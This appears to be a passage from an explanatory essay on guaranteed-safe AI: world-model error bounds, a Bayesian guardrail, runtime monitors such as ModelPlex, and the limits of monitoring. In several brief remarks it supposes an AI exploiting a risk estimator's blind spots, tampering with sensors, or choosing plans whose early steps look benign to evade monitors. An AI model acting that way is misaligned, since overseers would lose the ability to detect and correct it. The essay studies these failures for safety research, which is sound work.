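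The practical algorithm discourages large changes to the policy but does not forbid them, because enforcing the limit is much harder. On 57 Atari games with added randomness, it scored higher and predicted the next state more accurately than the two methods Delgrange and colleagues compared it with. A variant that trained its policy only on trajectories generated by the model learned to play some games, but its median score was below that of the comparison methods. Good game scores are weak evidence about rare harms.

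Delgrange's later paper describes current estimates of such errors as conservative and often static, because they assume either a fixed source of data or a fully explored environment. It proposes updating the estimates as the system learns, so that a verifier could treat the forklift shortcut as uncertified until there is enough data about it. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments.

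Better predictions do not necessarily make a model safer. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 163 works, argues that safety "cannot be inferred from predictive accuracy alone", because harm arises from the whole chain of observation, memory, prediction, planning, action and feedback. In the survey's example, a robot approaches an obstacle hidden from view. If the robot's memory loses the obstacle's position, the model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses it, and a delay in the controls may leave too little time to stop.

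A world model can have a lower average error than another and still be less safe. Suppose model A misplaces every obstacle by 10 centimetres. Model B misplaces obstacles by 1 centimetre but misses them altogether in 1 step out of 1,000, which we count as an error of 20 metres. B's average error is only about 3 centimetres, but no practical safety margin would make its errors harmless. For A, a margin of slightly more than 10 centimetres would be enough.

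Wang and colleagues give a related warning about models that learn only what a task requires. Such a model can treat two situations as the same because they lead to the same reward, even when one requires a different action for safety. A delivery model trained to predict arrival times, for example, could ignore whether a person is standing beside the route. Video predictions can also look realistic but get the physics wrong. The survey mainly reviews existing work and does not measure how often such failures happen, but its argument is a good reason not to substitute a model's test score for ε.

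### The Bayesian route

The statistical methods discussed so far assume that future data will resemble past data. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) replace this assumption with a different one in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* As in Bengio's original proposal, they weigh many theories of how the world works. Each theory has a prior weight, set before any data arrive, that rises or falls according to how well the theory predicts the data. The updated weights are called the posterior.

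Averaging the theories' predictions of harm can underestimate the danger when the true theory is in the minority. If one of the theories is true, using the most pessimistic prediction would always be safe, but some of the theories may be absurd. Bengio and colleagues therefore use the most pessimistic prediction among the theories that remain plausible.

To decide which theories are plausible, rank them by posterior weight and choose a small number α. Keep a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. Let w be the prior weight of the true theory. If α < δ·w, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action considered,

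P(harm in reality) ≤ the highest P(harm) under any theory kept

The proof tracks the true theory's posterior weight. Unlucky data can lower this weight, but on average its inverse, which starts at 1/w, never rises. A standard inequality then implies that the chance of the inverse ever reaching 1/(δw) is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight always stays above δw, which is more than α. Because the weights sum to 1, the true theory is then always among those kept, so the highest prediction of harm among them is at least as high as the true theory's.

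This bound works even when conditions change. Consider two theories about the racing car, one in which every laser ray returns and one in which some walls reflect rays away. In a hallway with the reflective surfaces covered, both predict the same scans, so if the second theory had a prior weight of 10%, it still has 10% after a thousand runs. A guardrail based on this bound would use the second theory's prediction before the car entered the uncovered hallway, and could refuse to let it enter. A conformal margin calibrated in the covered hallway would give no warning.

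But if nobody included the true theory, it has no prior weight and no value of α satisfies the condition. Bengio and colleagues note that with independent data the posterior then settles on the listed theories closest to the truth, and a theory can be close to the truth on ordinary data but badly wrong about a rare harm.

A positive weight may also be too small to help. A common kind of prior halves a theory's weight for each extra bit needed to describe it. A true theory that needs 100 bits would have a weight of about 10⁻³⁰, so α would have to be even smaller. The guardrail would then have to consider an enormous number of theories, and for almost any action at least one of them might predict harm.

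Bengio and colleagues tested the bound in a game where the true theory was certain to be among those considered. In each round, the player chooses one of ten actions. The rewards depend on a hidden string of ten zeros and ones, so there are 1,024 theories, all equally likely at first. The game lasts up to 25 rounds, but it "explodes" and ends if a reward exceeds a threshold. The team ran 10,000 games for each version of the guardrail.

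With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the player rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions, and the player died often. Values in between performed much like simple averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The guarantee applies only when α is very small. It requires α to be below 1/1,024 even for δ = 1, where the guarantee is vacuous. At larger values of α, the bound held much more often than the theory guarantees, mostly because it overestimated the risk of fairly safe actions. For actions with a 50% chance of harm, it usually underestimated the risk.

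The game also shows how risk adds up over many steps, even when the risk of each action is limited. One guardrail had access to the true theory and rejected any action with more than a 10% chance of harm. The player still died often, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each give about a 93% chance of dying.

Bengio and colleagues list several problems to solve before the method could be used as a safeguard. Computing the posterior exactly is usually infeasible, so they expect to train a neural network to estimate it, and that network will make its own errors. An AI that proposes actions might learn to find the ones whose risk the network underestimates.

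The data may also not determine what counts as harm. A theory that predicts when harm happens and a theory that predicts when sensors record harm fit every observation equally well until someone or something tampers with the sensors, so no amount of earlier data will favour the first theory. If α is small enough, the guardrail keeps both theories. If the first theory treats tampering as harmful, the guardrail could use that theory's prediction to block the first attempt to tamper.

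## Can a system notice in time that its world model is wrong?

Proponents' remaining reply is to check the world model while the system runs. Dalrymple and colleagues want the relevant parts of the model to be "auditable or monitorable at run time". If observations suggest that the model is inaccurate, a trustworthy backup should take over from the AI and bring about a safe state. After the paper's announcement, one reader objected that a guarantee relative to a model is a problem if nobody knows what happens when the world deviates from it. The answer was that guarantees don't need an entirely accurate model, as in cryptography or the verification of aeroplane controllers, and that people could monitor the AI's surroundings for signs of error.

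In practice, engineers first turn the assumptions of the proof into conditions that sensors can check. A program called a runtime monitor then compares each observation with what the model allows. If a check fails, a fallback controller takes over, with its own proof that relies on weaker assumptions. This prevents harm only if:

- sensors can detect the violation,
- they detect it early enough to act, and
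- the fallback is still safe after the assumption has failed.

### Turning a proof into a monitor

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes a method that derives monitors automatically from a verified model. Its running example is a water tank whose level x must stay between 0 and a maximum m. A controller chooses the net flow f into the tank, between −1 and 1 litre per second, and makes a new decision at least every ε seconds. The model therefore only allows flows up to (m − x)/ε, which can't overfill the tank before the next decision. In this model, the tank provably never overflows.

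A monitor that checked for overflow would react too late. ModelPlex instead checks whether the model could have moved from the previous measured state to the current one. If x is the previous level, and x⁺, f⁺ and t⁺ are the new level, the flow and the time since the last decision, the monitor requires

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f⁺·t⁺, 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε, x ≥ 0 and x⁺ ≥ 0

A theorem prover finds these conditions by trying to prove that the model can get from any state to any other. The attempt fails because this is false, and whatever is left unproved becomes the monitor. Checking the conditions takes only simple arithmetic, and Mitsch and Platzer bound the rounding errors so that they can only make the monitor stricter.

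They prove that if the tank starts in a permitted state and every pair of successive measurements passes, every measured state is safe. Each pass means the model contains a path between the two states. Joined, these paths lead from the permitted start to the current state, and the original proof covers every state the model can reach. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which applies the method to a safety model for self-driving cars, describes each new state as inheriting the safety proof.

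This supports the claim that a guarantee doesn't need an entirely accurate model. One only has to show that the model has matched the measurements so far, not that it is right in advance. The possible faults don't have to be listed either, because a leak, a blocked pipe and a broken valve all show up as a level that differs from x + f⁺·t⁺.

But the theorem covers only states that the sensors have already measured. Suppose the tank's maximum is 100 litres, the level is 99.5 litres, and decisions are a second apart. The controller may choose a flow of 0.5 litres per second. If the valve sticks and lets in 1 litre per second, the next measurement is 100.5 litres, and the check fails only after the tank has overflowed.

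Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a prediction monitor, which checks before each decision takes effect whether a deviation of up to a stated size could make the next state unsafe. If the real flow can differ from the chosen one by up to 0.2, the monitor approves a flow of at most 0.3 at 99.5 litres. The stuck valve would still cause an overflow, because its error is larger than 0.2. They say that safety guarantees are impossible if the real system can be arbitrarily far from the model. Without a bound on the deviation, the fallback is only a best effort. The fallback also has to work despite the fault, so it can't be a command to close the stuck valve.

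A third monitor checks each command before it reaches the machine and replaces any that the model does not allow with one proved safe. An unverified controller, such as a large neural network, can then run behind the monitor, much like the AI behind Ammann and Goldhaber's gate. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares this with Simplex, an older design that switches from an untrusted controller to a trusted one. ModelPlex monitors come with proofs and check the surroundings as well as the controller.

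Sensors are noisy, so the equation for the water level would almost never hold exactly, and a monitor for the exact model would often trigger the fallback. Engineers can widen the model to allow for expected noise, but the monitor then also accepts real faults smaller than the allowance. Some quantities can't be measured directly. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) covers cases where a violation shows up only through its physical effects. It concludes that, in the model, the system could recover if the fallback stepped in at the start of the violation. The delay before the effects become measurable therefore matters.

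### Finding out about the wet road

When the car starts to brake on the wet road, a monitor could detect within a fraction of a second that the car is slowing at 4 m/s² rather than the 5 m/s² assumed in its proof. But the car is 12 m from the obstacle, needs 12.5 m to stop and is already braking as hard as it can.

The violation was observable, but the car detected it too late. The car could find out earlier by briefly braking hard while the obstacle is still far away, or avoid the problem by driving more slowly when a sensor detects rain.

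| What the car checks | When it checks | Result on the wet road |
|---|---|---|
| Deceleration during the emergency stop | 12 m from the obstacle | Hits the obstacle at 2 m/s |
| Deceleration in a short brake test | 25 m from the obstacle | Brakes from 13 m and stops in time |
| Rain, with a speed limit of 9.5 m/s when wet | Before the approach | Stops in 11.3 m |

The brake test is at 25 m because a car travelling at 10 m/s can still stop from there on ice, where it decelerates at 2 m/s². Someone therefore still has to specify the worst road the car might meet, just as with a pessimistic model. But the car no longer has to drive as if every road were icy. On a dry road, a 0.2-second test slows it by about 1 m/s.

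Neither repair is complete. The test covers only the road where the car is, so it can miss a patch of oil closer to the obstacle. The rain sensor measures rain, not grip, so it won't detect oil or a road still wet after a shower. If the brakes fail entirely, finding out early helps only if the car has a fallback that doesn't use them.

### Keeping several models until observations rule them out

A system can also start with several models and discard those that turn out to be wrong. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, give each candidate model its own safety proof and ModelPlex monitors. The system may take only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate. If a measurement contradicts a candidate, the system drops that candidate and usually has more actions to choose from.

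The system provably never enters an unsafe state if one of the candidate models is accurate. The accurate model never contradicts a measurement, so it stays on the list, and every action has to be safe according to it. Another version of the system chooses safe actions to tell the candidates apart. If each wrong candidate can always be exposed by some action that is safe under all the candidates, the chance that any wrong one stays on the list falls towards zero.

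In a simulated cruise controller, an unknown factor changed how strongly the car responded to commands. Over 1,000 training episodes, the method had no safety violations and avoided 204 more crashes than an earlier single-model method by Fulton and others. The experiments assumed that the true model was on the list, so they did not test what happens when it is missing.

For the braking car, the list might contain a dry road (5 m/s²), a wet road (4) and ice (2). At first the car has to leave room to stop on ice. After a brake test measures 5 m/s², it drops the other two and may wait to brake until it is 10 m from the obstacle. If the road then becomes wet, the one remaining candidate is false and the theorem no longer applies. In another of their simulations, where a car crosses an intersection and then has to avoid a pedestrian, Fulton and Platzer restore the full list between the two tasks.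 A real car would have to restore the list whenever the surface might have changed.

The basic algorithm as published also has a gap. It allows an action if every remaining candidate model approves it. If measurements have ruled out all the candidates, this condition is trivially true, so the system allows every action just when all its models are known to be wrong. The theorem avoids this case by assuming that at least one candidate is accurate. In practice, an empty list should trigger the fallback.

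### Choosing assumptions that fail early

*Introspective Environment Modeling* (Seshia, 2019) proposes starting from the system and working out what it needs from its surroundings, whereas the methods above start from a model and then check it. The approach is meant for situations where designers don't know how the things around a system will behave, or even which things will be there. The aim is to find the weakest assumptions that guarantee safety, take little computation to check, and stop holding well before the system becomes unsafe, leaving time to switch to a degraded mode with a weaker guarantee.

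In Seshia's example, an autonomous car drives at 20 m/s past five slower cars, A to E, in the next lane, any of which might pull out. The car needs 40 m to stop. Nobody can prove that it will never hit anything, because it can't sense everything, so Seshia uses a weaker property: for the next two seconds, the car will not hit any object its sensors detect. C, D and E are beyond the stopping distance, so the car is safe if A moves sideways at less than 1 m/s and B at less than 0.5 m/s. The car can estimate these speeds and recheck them every few milliseconds, without predicting what the other drivers intend.

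Seshia derived the conditions by hand and calls the process somewhat tedious. It is also easy to get wrong. Stopping from 20 m/s in 40 m at constant deceleration takes four seconds, so the two-second window covers only half of the stopping time, and the limit for B may have to be lower. A monitor would apply the wrong limit without any sign of a problem. This is a good reason to have algorithms derive the conditions, as Seshia recommends and as ModelPlex does for its own monitors. Seshia describes an approach for a simplified case in which the road is a grid and the car must warn a human driver some minimum time before it can no longer cope.

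The guarantee also depends on a model of which readings the sensors can produce. For the F1/10 car, a model that left out reflections would have led to wrong assumptions about these readings too, but a monitor could have exposed the mistake. The car moves at most 24 centimetres between readings, so if the distance measured by a ray along a straight wall jumps from 1.5 to 5 metres, the geometric model must be wrong.

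### Correcting a learned world model

When the world model is a neural network trained on camera images, there are no equations to turn into a monitor. *When World Models Lie*, a paper from September 2026, uses the model's prediction errors instead. Its world model compresses each image into a list of numbers and predicts the next list. When the next image arrives, the system compares the prediction with the list it infers from the image. Recent errors determine the size of a region around the next prediction, and the system searches this region for the most dangerous state. If that state looks too dangerous, a separate safety policy overrides the planned action.

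The first test used a simulated car that avoids obstacles. The team trained the world model on 1,500 trajectories and then added a slippery zone where the car moves 1.5 times as fast. The prediction error rose sharply when the car entered the zone, and the safety policy steered it away in time. The car crashed with each of three other safety filters. One cannot adapt during operation. Another trains several predictors and treats disagreement between them as a warning, but they all made similar predictions, so they were wrong together. The last compares the system's safety estimate with another estimate based on the same world model, and the two estimates agreed. A monitor therefore has to compare the model with observations, because a wrong model can still be consistent with itself.

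In a second simulation, a robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With ordinary prediction errors, the new method had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the others. When the team changed the timing of the predictions or delayed the images, the new method had the highest success rate. The filter based on disagreement had fewer failures, but it often stopped the arm from finishing the task. The new method also left more tasks unfinished than before, because the ordinary controller had not learned to continue after an intervention.

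The hardware test used a robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The team replayed 120 recorded attempts, half of them failures, under each of four filters and counted how many failures each filter prevented. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, the new method and the disagreement filter prevented many failures, while the other two prevented few. When the images arrived ten steps (about two-thirds of a second) late, the new method prevented twice as many failures as the best alternative.

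These results are encouraging, but they come from one arm and one task, and the recordings replayed fixed commands until a filter intervened. According to the paper, the method is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee. The bound described earlier on how often errors exceed the margin is weak at the settings used on the real arm. For a run of 100 steps, or about seven seconds, it allows such errors in up to 62% of steps, with 75% confidence. Even this bound may not hold once the safety policy intervenes, because the run may then no longer resemble the calibration runs.

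The method can only detect errors that affect the compressed list. Like the delivery model that ignores people beside its route, the network may discard a detail that matters for safety, and its predictions would still match the observations.

### Delayed, hidden and irreversible effects

All of these systems get feedback on their actions within a second or so, but a general AI often would not. Suppose an assistant gives a million pieces of medical advice a day, and a certain kind of bad advice takes 30 days to cause noticeable harm. Even a monitor that works perfectly would detect the first cases only after the assistant had given 30 million pieces of advice.

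Other effects never reach a sensor. The world model for such an assistant has to describe what people do after reading its answers, and the assistant usually doesn't find out. Collecting enough information to check the model's assumptions about people would mean watching them closely, which many would reasonably refuse. An AI pursuing a harmful goal could also choose a plan whose early steps match the model's predictions.

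Monitoring helps least with harms that no fallback can undo, which are the harms that most need a guarantee. If an AI publishes instructions for making a pathogen, switching it off does not remove them from other people's computers. The only useful check comes before publication, when there are no effects to observe yet, so the decision depends on the world model's prediction.

Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that switching a system off can be dangerous, for example when it is driving a car. They also suggest approving an AI for a limited time, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. This makes the proof easier and limits how long the AI can act on a wrong model, but its actions can still have effects after the approval ends, as when an AI approved for one day sends an email whose consequences take a year.

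False alarms are a further problem. If a guarantee relies on 100 assumptions, and the monitor for each one independently gives a false alarm in one hour out of 1,000, there is a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm in any given hour. A system that switched to its fallback each time would do so about twice a day. People would be tempted to make the monitors less sensitive. A general AI would need many more monitors.

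### Where monitoring can work

Monitoring is much more promising for systems with fast, visible effects and a safe way to stop. Some of the narrower uses that proponents suggest are like this:

- A DNA synthesiser could read back a sample of each sequence before releasing it and destroy the product if it doesn't match the order. The check comes before any harm and the fallback is simple.
- In a data centre, software can measure how much computing each job uses and suspend a job that exceeds its limit. This would protect a cap on computing well. It would protect secrets less well, since nobody can undo a leak.
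- When an AI translates an old program into a safer language, the proof that both behave alike may hold only for certain inputs. A small program can check each input first and send unusual ones to the original program, which is no worse than before.

An AI that balances a power grid is a harder case. Operators can measure the grid's state continuously, so they would discover many model errors quickly. But shutting down the AI could cause a blackout. Any fallback has to take over within seconds and keep the grid running without the forecast that just proved wrong.
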